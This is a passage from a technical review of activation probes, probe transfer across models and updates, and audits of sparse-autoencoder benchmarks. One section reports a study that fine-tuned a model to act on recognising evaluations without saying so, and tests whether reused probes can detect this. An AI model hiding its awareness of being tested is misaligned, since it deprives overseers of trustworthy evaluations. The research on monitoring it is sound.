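The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarce. This is encouraging because the negatives are examples of ordinary behaviour, which are easy to collect. But the benefit didn't clearly transfer from emails to text messages, where the extra negatives raised the email probes' AUROC by 0.012 and lowered their recall by 0.031.

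Doubling the number of positives with spam written by GPT-4o-mini raised the probes' AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real examples. Multiplying the number by ten or twenty made the probes worse on average, perhaps because they began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

In the Qwen3 family, probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples. If Tyagi and Heimersheim filtered the emails separately for each model, the smaller models had easier tests, which makes the trend more convincing. However, they acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for current models. They tested only one on-policy task, on one model, so it is unclear whether a few examples would be enough for subtler misbehaviour.

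### Moving a vector to another model

A probe's weights don't normally fit another model, because separately trained networks have no common axes. Suppose that one layer produces an activation $x$ and the next multiplies it by a matrix $W$. Rotate every activation by $Q$ and replace $W$ with $WQ^{T}$. The result is the same as before:

$$WQ^{T}(Qx) = Wx$$

Rotating a network's activations by a matrix $Q$ and adjusting its weights to compensate doesn't change its behavior, but a probe $\theta$ has to become $Q\theta$. Some parts of real networks act on single entries, so this doesn't work for every rotation. But nothing in training makes the axes match between two networks that start from different random weights, and their activations may not even have the same number of entries.

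Researchers can try to learn the translation. They run models A and B on the same ordinary sentences and fit a linear map in each direction:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b, \qquad h_A \approx N h_B + c$$

This takes no concept labels. A steering vector $\delta$ is a difference between activations, so the offset $b$ cancels and the vector becomes $M\delta$ in model B. To use A's probe on B, we translate B's activation back into A's space and score it there:

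$$\theta^{T}(N h_B + c) = (N^{T}\theta)^{T} h_B + \text{constant}$$

The transferred probe is therefore $N^{T}\theta$. If the two spaces differ only by a rotation, both rules give the same vector, but otherwise they usually don't.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned such maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe transferred from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained on Pythia-160M. They also transferred vectors that change the language of a model's response between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for more common ones.

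Sadeghi and Becker transferred vectors between models from different companies, using maps between the models fitted on 12,800 Wikipedia texts. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of the margin by which the target model's own probes beat the chance AUROC of 0.5. If the target model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.97, the transferred probe would therefore have one between 0.88 and 0.93. Transferred difference-in-means vectors kept 44–93% of their steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

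AUROC makes the probes look somewhat better than they are, because it changes little near 1. Measured by how far apart the two classes' scores are, transferred probes kept 65–79% of the separation and beat steering in nine of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fit the TruthfulQA answers and Yelp reviews less well than they fit Wikipedia, so part of the loss may come from the unlabelled text used to fit them.

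Other papers use different data to map vectors from one model to another. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) matches the vectors that two models use to turn activations into words. In most cases, steering vectors transferred from smaller Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter one had effects similar to the originals. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation to some of the concepts that two models share and tests it on others. It reports that language and vision models approximately agree up to a rotation. If that holds widely, researchers could translate many vectors at once, but they would still need a list of shared concepts to fit the rotation.

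Another approach is to train one SAE on several models at once, as *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) does for three image networks, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. At each training step, the SAE encodes one network's activations as a sparse set of latents and reconstructs the activations of all three networks from them. Each latent then has one meaning and a direction in each network.

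The SAE explained 59–77% of the variation in a network's activations when it encoded those same activations, but only 25–45% when it encoded another network's. More than 1,000 of its 6,144 latents responded about equally often in all three networks, but often to different images. Even among the 100 or so most important latents, 50–80% of responses occurred in all three networks at once. Some latents, including several for perspective lines, responded almost only in DINOv2, and no map can transfer a concept to a network that doesn't represent it.

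### Probes after a model update

Fine-tuning should cause fewer problems, since the fine-tuned model starts with the original's weights and axes. Truth probes trained before fine-tuning often still work afterward. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compares probes trained on the base version of Mistral-7B with probes trained on its instruction-tuned version. On four datasets, the base model's probes ranged from 0.16 points less accurate to 4.72 points more accurate than the others. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that a probe trained on Llama-2-7B-chat was 69% accurate on that model and 75% accurate on a further fine-tuned version.

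Other concepts are less stable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and left the probes unchanged. Some updates quantised the model, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. The counts in the table are of combinations of model, concept, update, layer and training sample.

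| Update | Combinations | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is large, but the combinations are far from independent. The 720 in the LoRA row come from three kinds of fine-tuning (general, safety and privacy) on each of two models, and the 240 in the QLoRA row come from safety training only. Duan calls QLoRA the most damaging update, but comparing the two rows means comparing safety training alone with an average over all three kinds.

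Across all updates, 57% of the combinations for detecting personal information had large drops, compared with 8% of those for "refusal-compliance". Duan takes the 8% figure as evidence that retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe for it. But the refusal-compliance labels separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe, and don't record whether the model refused. The result therefore shows that probes for unsafe prompts usually survived, but is weak evidence about probes for refusal.

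Probes retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the loss, so most of the information the old probes missed was still in the activations. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. In a smaller test, this fixed all 111 combinations that needed repair, though recovering only half of the lost AUROC counted as a fix. The average scores for personal information and harmful prompts still returned to about their original levels.

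Realigning the activations suits these concepts because their labels describe the prompt and stay correct after the model is updated. If fine-tuning teaches a model a new secret, the old labels for what it is hiding become wrong, and realignment can't correct them.

Leask and Al Moubayed offer another remedy in *Probing by Analogy*. They rewrite a probe as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations:

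$$\theta \approx \sum_{i=1}^{10} a_i x_i$$

If the updated model's space has only rotated, the same weighted sum of its activations for the same ten texts gives the rotated probe. Leask and Al Moubayed find that simple transformations of this general kind partly explain the poor transfer from base to fine-tuned models in some cases. A sharp drop in a probe's accuracy may therefore exaggerate how much a model's representations have changed.

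### Reused probes for evaluation awareness

A November 2026 study, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, evaluated reused probes under harder conditions. The study fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its response whenever it recognised that it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. It then applied ten probes built on the original model to the fine-tuned one and checked whether they could predict the symbol before it appeared.

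Four probes came from contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". One used all 16 prompt pairs from Hua and colleagues, one used four of them, and two used a single pair from elsewhere. Just before the model began its reasoning, these four probes had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 over four test sets. The best of the ten probes, trained on examples of the original model's reasoning about tests, reached 0.661.

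The 16-pair probe scored 0.931 on BIG-Bench Hard, but each prompt there began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. On the other three test sets, the probe scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

Fine-tuning may have moved the relevant direction, as it did for some of Duan's probes, but the 16-pair vector still worked for steering. Adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations raised the frequency of the symbol on harmful HarmBench requests from 5% to 41%, more than any other vector could without harming performance. If fine-tuning had completely changed the axes, the vector would probably not have had this effect.

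A mismatch between the prompts and the test seems more likely. The 16 pairs state outright whether the model is in a test, but the fine-tuned model had to infer this from cues. It used the symbol on 99.7% of MMLU's multiple-choice questions and only 5% of HarmBench requests, so it seems to have relied largely on the exam-like format that also confounds evaluation-awareness datasets. Training a probe on the fine-tuned model's activations, with the symbol as the label, would help separate the two explanations. If that probe did well, the activations contained the information and the reused probes failed to detect it.

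The best probe's advantage may not come from on-policy data, meaning text that the original model wrote, because the probe also had about 800 positive training examples instead of 16 or fewer. Even so, it scored close to chance on two of the four test sets.

### Why so much research uses Gemma 2

Most of these studies use whichever models already have suitable tools. Comparing probes with SAEs requires a model with public SAEs, and Google DeepMind released a large set for Gemma 2 in 2024. AxBench and SAEBench rely heavily on Gemma 2, as do many of the studies of confounds, deception and transfer. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a public SAE for Gemma 2 9B and one for layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B, the same layer they probed. For Qwen3 they had to use transcoders, a related kind of network, and they found neither SAEs nor transcoders for the 32-billion-parameter version. Qwen-Scope has since added SAEs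 for seven Qwen models.

Researchers also inherit models when they reuse each other's code. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, adapted software from an earlier project for its *attention probes* study. It kept that project's datasets, two models (Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B) and even the same three layers in each.

Using the same model makes results easier to compare, but ten studies of Gemma 2 are not ten independent tests of a claim about language models. Sadeghi and Becker tested three models, and only some of their results held in all three. The best probing direction differed from the best steering direction in every model, and in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. But using a probe to decide when to steer a model towards admitting ignorance met their criteria only in Qwen. The typical variance of an activation entry also differed widely, from about 0.01 in Llama to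 between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3, so a steering strength in absolute units that suits one would be useless in the other.

Results can also differ between versions of the same model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes transfer much better between ordinary truth datasets and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in base models than in chat models. Someone who studied only base models might conclude that a truth probe also detects sycophancy, then find that it fails to do so in the chat models people use.

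The strongest current models are larger than Gemma 2, often reason at length before answering, and increasingly work as agents. Outside researchers usually can't read their activations, so it is hard to know which results hold for them. Tests on large open models such as Kimi K3 help, but the FIBS results show that even these models can differ from one another.

Consecutive versions of a frontier model can differ in the property that a probe is meant to detect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3% of tests. A probe trained on spontaneous mentions would have fewer examples to learn from in the newer model, and those examples might represent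 a smaller part of what the model recognises.

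## Audits of standard benchmark suites

Studying the same few models lets researchers compare a new SAE with dozens of older ones on identical tests. Two audits have examined how useful those tests are. The first, from February 2025, tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, using 113 classification datasets that later became a benchmark. The second, from May 2026, tested the benchmarks themselves, including that one.

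### Do SAEs make better probes?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) objected that most papers judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations, which is easy to measure but isn't the reason people use SAEs. They chose probing as a more practical test. If latents match concepts, a probe limited to a few latents has fewer misleading directions to choose from than a probe on the raw activations, which should help when training data are scarce or faulty.

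The suite has 113 yes/no tasks, almost all from other people's datasets. The tasks include judging whether a headline made the front page, whether a historical figure was a politician and whether a sentence is grammatical. The researchers had originally collected the datasets for other purposes and dropped some, so the task IDs run from 5 to 163. Seven tasks, on product reviews, programming languages and news topics, came from an early version of SAEBench.

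For each task, they ran Gemma 2 9B on the texts and took the last token's activation at layer 20. To build an SAE probe, they encoded these activations with an SAE, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared the SAE probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

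With 113 tasks, an SAE probe was bound to come first somewhere. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether SAE probes would improve the choices of a researcher who already has the ordinary methods, $P$. Let $\text{best}(P)$ be the method with the highest AUROC on validation data. Then

$$\text{gain} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best}(P \cup \text{SAE probes})\big) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best}(P)\big).$$

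The researcher chooses a probe by its validation score, without seeing the test data, so picking a lucky test score can't create a gain. The gain is negative if an SAE probe scores best on the validation data but does worse on the test data. With plentiful, balanced data, this rule selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

They then tried four harder conditions:

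| Condition | What they changed | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No gain |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No better than logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Other languages, altered names and similar changes, on eight datasets | Worse than logistic regression |

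In the last two conditions the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The main results also held on Llama-3.1-8B, where they repeated every experiment except the tests on shifted data.

The rule has small biases in both directions. Adding several SAE probes at once gives them more chances to score well on the validation data by luck, but Kantamneni and colleagues chose which SAEs to use partly by their test scores, which favours the SAEs. Neither bias seems large enough to hide a useful improvement, since SAE probes also lost in direct comparisons.

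A latent can respond to fewer inputs than its label suggests. For example, one described as responding to "mentions of living rooms or parlors" had an AUROC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

The choice of baseline also affected the results. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that combine latents from all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues compared such probes with ordinary ones that read only the last token. The SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% when both kinds read only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. These percentages match nine, one and four wins out of 46, although Kantamneni and colleagues report using 60 datasets for this test.

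### Faults in the 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues also identified the single latent that best classified each dataset and examined the texts that activated it. In doing so, they found errors in the data.

CoLA is a standard collection of sentences labelled for grammaticality. One latent, which had an AUROC of 0.76 on CoLA, seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences where the latent and the labels differed were ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA labels as correct. The researchers then had three language models judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. In an earlier check by CoLA's creators, native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels. The models may have been too strict, since one of the sentences they flagged contains "what all I said", which is normal in some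 dialects.

On the disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the models more often than logistic regression did. This is weak evidence in the latent's favor, because there are only two labels. Any classifier that disagrees with CoLA's label on those sentences must agree with the models, and logistic regression had learned to reproduce CoLA's labels. Over all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

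Another task was to distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.82, and its automatic label was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that ChatGPT's texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. Every probe in the study read the last token, which contains this cue.

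The appendix lists other tasks that may be flawed. A latent for questions beginning with "Why?" detected questions about causes with an AUROC of 0.95. Three tasks on news topics look worse, because a single latent separated each of the three topics from other news with an AUROC of about 0.99. The same latent scored 1.000 on a task of identifying short texts. Length alone can't explain all three results, because at most one topic can have the shortest articles and one the longest. The examples with and without each topic were probably prepared differently.

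These errors can be found without SAEs. Logistic regression pointed to the same kind of mislabelled sentences in CoLA, and the ChatGPT probe responded most to punctuation when run on ordinary text. Inspecting what the classifier had learned was the useful step, and anyone who reuses the data can do it.

### From an experiment to a benchmark

The code and datasets then became *sae-probes*, a Python package. According to PyPI's *SAE Probes Benchmark* page, the package runs the tasks on any SAE that the SAELens software can load. It has settings for plentiful, scarce and imbalanced data, and the page recommends plentiful data for standard benchmarking. The documentation doesn't mention the mislabelled sentences or the punctuation.

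Kantamneni and colleagues originally used the datasets to compare SAEs with ordinary probes, but the benchmark uses them to compare SAEs with each other. The package runs ordinary probes only as a separate step, so someone could rank ten SAEs without noticing that logistic regression outperforms them all. The original results also give a reason for caution about ranking SAEs this way. Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues found a slight upward trend in probing scores that wasn't statistically significant.

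*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) added the collection after its own publication. SAE designers had mostly been optimising reconstruction, so the paper proposed eight kinds of measurement and applied them to more than 200 SAEs. Its own probing test has 35 yes/no tasks drawn from only five datasets.

### What SAEBench measures

David Chanin, who co-authored SAEBench, later audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He left out the tests that diagnose one specific fault or need a chat model.

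| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a probe on one or a few latents classifies texts from five datasets |
| sae-probes | The same for the 113 tasks, with the probe's penalty on large weights chosen by cross-validation |
| Automatic labels | How well a language model can predict a latent's responses from a description |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, and leave others alone |
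| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents can stop a probe from relying on a confound |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class damages the probe for that class and spares the others |

SCR starts with a probe that has learned a confound on purpose. The researchers train it on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it can use either profession or gender. They then set the $N$ latents most closely associated with gender to zero and test the probe on biographies in which gender and profession are independent:

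$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, and the unbiased probe was trained on balanced data. If removing latents raises accuracy from 65% to 74%, and an unbiased probe reaches 95%, the score is (74 − 65)/(95 − 65), or 0.3. Since the gender labels in *Bias in Bios* come from pronouns, an SAE could score well on this dataset by having clean latents for "he" and "she".

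TPP trains a separate probe for each of several classes, such as dentist and accountant, then removes the latents most important to one probe. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the others. SCR and TPP both use only *Bias in Bios* and a set of Amazon reviews, both also among the five sparse probing datasets. A quirk in the biographies could therefore affect three of the six tests.

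### Running the same test five times

Chanin first took a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, and evaluated it five times, changing only the random seed. Any difference between the five scores is therefore noise in the test.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
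| Automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is for a researcher who runs the test once on each of two SAEs. For sparse probing, each score has a standard deviation of 0.009, and the difference between two independent scores has one that is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. For 95% confidence we would normally multiply this by 1.96. But the 0.009 is itself an estimate from only five runs, so the right multiplier is 2.78:

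$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.009 \approx 0.035$$

If one SAE scores 0.722 and another 0.750, the difference could easily be noise. Averaging three runs for each SAE would lower the threshold to about 0.020 by Chanin's formula. The paper's rounded multiplier gives 0.014, which seems to be a mistake.

TPP is the least reliable for comparing SAEs because its scores are so small. With ten latents removed, the mean score is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.010, so two SAEs' scores would have to differ by more than the mean to be distinguishable.

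RAVEL's overall score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone. Across runs, each part has a standard deviation of almost 0.02, but the average has one of only 0.001, so when one part rises, the other must fall by nearly the same amount. The overall score is stable, but researchers shouldn't rely on either part from a single run.

### SAEs with known features

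A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality, which aren't available for real language models because nobody has a list of the models' true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data for this purpose in *SynthSAEBench*. They chose 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions as the "features". Each artificial activation is a weighted sum of about 34 features, plus a constant. To make the data more realistic, they made some features much more common than others, added correlations between features, and arranged 10,880 features in trees. A child feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, just as a text about golden retrievers is also about dogs.

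Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on these data, using five designs at seven sparsity levels. The main measure of true quality pairs each latent with a different feature so that their directions match as well as possible, then averages the pairs' cosine similarities. The table shows how well SAEBench's scores ranked the 35 SAEs, where 1 means the same order as true quality and −1 means the reverse. "Few" means 1 latent for probing and 10 for the other tests, and "many" means 16 for probing and 500 for the others.

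| Test | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features that the SAE has no room for | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does reasonably well but can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP is unrelated to quality at ten latents, and it tracks quality better on features that the SAE was too small to learn than on those it could have learned.

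At ten latents, SCR seems acceptable except at the top of the scale. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, whose latents are the 4,096 most common features and respond exactly when those features are present. At ten latents, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Chanin doesn't explain this result, but the fixed number of latents may be the reason. In a perfect SAE, a confound occupies only one or two latents, so removing ten also removes eight or nine others that the probe may need. An SAE that spreads the confound over ten latents loses fewer useful ones. This would also explain why SCR ranks SAEs in roughly the wrong order when it removes 500 latents. If so, SCR could still rank mediocre SAEs correctly while penalising a much better one.

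Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with quality varies from 0.90 to −0.10 when the artificial data change, for example when features are active more often. But each variation has only five trained SAEs, so the individual correlations are very imprecise.

### Scores during training

The third test needs no artificial data. Chanin trained four quite different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens from Gemma 2 2B and evaluated them at 28 points during training. A score that measures SAE quality should mostly rise as training proceeds.

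Sparse probing, sae-probes, automatic labels and RAVEL's overall score all rose with longer training. TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs whenever 50 or more latents were removed. For two of the SAEs, SCR fell even at ten latents, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, which is substantial given that the public SAE scored only 0.174. The artificial data gave independent evidence against both metrics, which makes it less likely that longer training harmed the SAEs in some way that only SCR and TPP detect. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both.

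This matters for SAEBench's best-known conclusion, that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better although they reconstruct activations slightly less well. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, and each group has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it, which encourages general concepts in the first group. The conclusion is based partly on SCR and TPP with 20 latents removed, but also on sparse probing, RAVEL and a test for latents with arbitrary gaps, so it still has support without SCR and TPP. Matryoshka SAEs also matched the true features best on the artificial data. However, those data contain trees of general and specific features, the structure that Matryoshka SAEs are designed to learn.

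### When the seed picks the winner

Designers usually change one setting and look for a small improvement, and rarely compare SAEs as different as those four. Chanin imitated this by training four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points. The versions differ only in how many nested groups each training step uses.

Chanin then split the variation in each of 34 scores into differences between versions, between starting points and between checkpoints of the same run. For sparse probing with one latent, the version accounted for 5% of the variation and the starting point for 71%, so someone who trained each version once would mostly be comparing starting points. The version accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 scores. Four of those measure reconstruction or the share of latents in use, and the other three are RAVEL's overall score and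 sae-probes with one and with five latents.

Nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP at ten latents, gave a different winner for each starting point. This count is weaker evidence against the scores than it looks, because random winners would produce a higher one. The chance of three different winners among four versions would be $\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{4} = 0.375$, or about 13 of the 34 scores. Chanin acknowledges this and relies on the division of variation instead.

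Alternatively, the four versions may be about equally good, in which case a good benchmark shouldn't find a consistent winner. They differ consistently in reconstruction, but SAEBench was built because reconstruction is a poor guide to other aspects of quality. The consistent scores also favoured different versions, with reconstruction best at one group per step from every starting point and sae-probes with five latents best at two. Either way, a paper that trains each version once and reports a small improvement hasn't shown that its change caused the improvement.

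### Why the larger collection did better

Chanin judges sae-probes the most reliable of the six tests and gives two likely reasons, the number of datasets and the cross-validated penalty. Cross-validation matters because a fixed penalty may suit one SAE better than another. Chanin doesn't test the two reasons separately.

If every task added independent noise, going from 35 tasks to 113 would divide the standard deviation by $\sqrt{113/35} \approx 1.8$, from 0.009 to 0.005. The actual figure is 0.001. If tasks from the same dataset share all their noise, the original 35 tasks count as only 5, and dividing by $\sqrt{113/5} \approx 4.8$ gives 0.002, which is much closer. But this calculation treats the 113 tasks as fully independent, and 21 of them come from one source about two-word phrases such as "living room". The number of datasets therefore probably explains a large part of the improvement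 but not all of it.

The advantage also depends on the SAE. These are the standard deviations with one latent on all four SAEs that Chanin evaluated repeatedly:

| SAE | Sparse probing (5 datasets) | sae-probes (113 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 latents | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 latents | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.003 |

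Running the five original datasets with a cross-validated penalty would distinguish between the two explanations. The tests also differ in other ways. For example, sparse probing averages the latents over all the tokens in a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token.

Averaging over more datasets also reduces the effect of errors in any one of them. A faulty task contributes less than 1% of the average over 113 tasks, but one faulty dataset among five could change the ranking. Repeating the test doesn't reveal such errors, because the mislabelled CoLA sentences are the same in every run.

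Even the most reliable test, sae-probes, cannot detect a bad decoder. An SAE's encoder determines which latents respond, and its decoder holds their directions. Chanin shuffled the directions in a working SAE so that each latent had the wrong one. This ruins an SAE for steering, but the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, and sparse probing and automatic labels hardly changed, because none of these three tests uses the decoder. RAVEL's score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. If researchers follow Chanin's advice and drop SCR and TPP, RAVEL will be the only one of the six tests left that can detect a bad decoder.

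### SAEs with random parts

A benchmark should also give low scores to an SAE that hasn't learned much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this by training SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder fixed at random values. They also tried a milder version that kept each decoder direction's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The table gives averages over three seeds for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

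| SAE | Variation explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The SAE with the nearly random decoder also scored 0.88 for automatic labels, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

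It is too strong to say that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. The paper's headline comparison uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline is close on all of them. Across the paper's models and layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three seeds each, a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

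The baselines are also less random than they sound, because training can still change their directions substantially. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with a concept, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.3 with a concept, the sparse probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and the RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681.

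Chanin tried an SAE with a random encoder and decoder and got a much clearer separation. The random SAE scored 0.744 on sparse probing with five latents, compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE, and 0.291 on RAVEL, compared with 0.697. The tests can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a random one. But guessing scores 0.5 on these probing tasks, so the random SAE still gets about two thirds of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's score. With thousands of random latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept. This makes guessing too weak a baseline, as it was for Méloux and colleagues' probes on BERT.

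### Artificial features and one small model

Chanin's strongest evidence against TPP and SCR comes from artificial data in which every feature is a linear direction. Real models may represent some concepts in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their data as a minimum test, because an SAE that fails when this assumption holds is unlikely to work when it doesn't. That argument works for SAEs but is weaker for benchmarks, because a score could rank SAEs correctly on artificial features and still fail on real ones. A score might also fail on artificial features but do better on real concepts that are spread over many latents.

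SAE results on artificial data depend heavily on the details of the data. Korznikov and colleagues generated data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, one SAE design recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered only three features. When some features were much more common than others, the first design recovered 43%, and the other three they tested recovered 7–9%.

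Two of the six tests, automatic labels and RAVEL, have not been checked against known features. Chanin couldn't check them because automatic labels need real text and RAVEL needs a real language model. The evidence for them is that their scores have low noise and rise during training, but the same would be true of a score that measured an irrelevant side effect of training.

Apart from the repeated runs, all of Chanin's tests on real activations used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Karvonen and colleagues had already found that the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR disappeared in the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents professions and gender less clearly. Nobody has run the full audit on a larger model, which should represent the concepts more clearly and could change the ranking of the tests again.

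## Re-analyses of a contested benchmark result

Another way to check a benchmark is to change the choices behind one of its published rankings. The best-documented case is AxBench, which Stanford researchers released in January 2025 to compare methods of detecting concepts and steering models. Its subtitle includes the claim that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Two groups have since argued that the test underrated sparse autoencoders, and two more have extended the benchmark.

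### From SAE labels to labelled texts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced Concept500, a dataset built from the automatic labels of latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2. The researchers collected the labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes them. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini had written most of them. The researchers sampled 500 labels for each of four layers (layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter one) and treated each label as a concept. A typical concept is "terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

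For each concept, GPT-4o-mini answered 72 instructions and worked the concept into every answer, even where it made little sense. These answers are the positive examples. The 72 negative examples are ordinary answers that Gemma gave to other instructions. Each concept therefore has 144 training examples, plus about 72 more for evaluation.

All 500 concepts share one pool of training negatives, which seems to be very small. Each of the four training sets has 36,216 examples, of which 36,000 are positives (72 per concept), leaving 216. Sharing the negatives saves money, but it means they don't depend on the concept. One concept in the paper's list is "statements about the nature and condition of entities". Almost any answer contains such a statement, so a perfect detector would respond to many negatives and get a lower score as a result.

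The evaluation set also has *hard negatives*. To make them, GPT-4o-mini listed up to ten words related to the concept, looked for an unrelated meaning of each word, and wrote an answer using the word in that sense. For mathematical roots, the answer might mention the root of a plant. A classifier that only looks for the word "root" would wrongly label this answer as an example of the concept. Very broad or very specific concepts have no hard negatives, because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to list no words for them.

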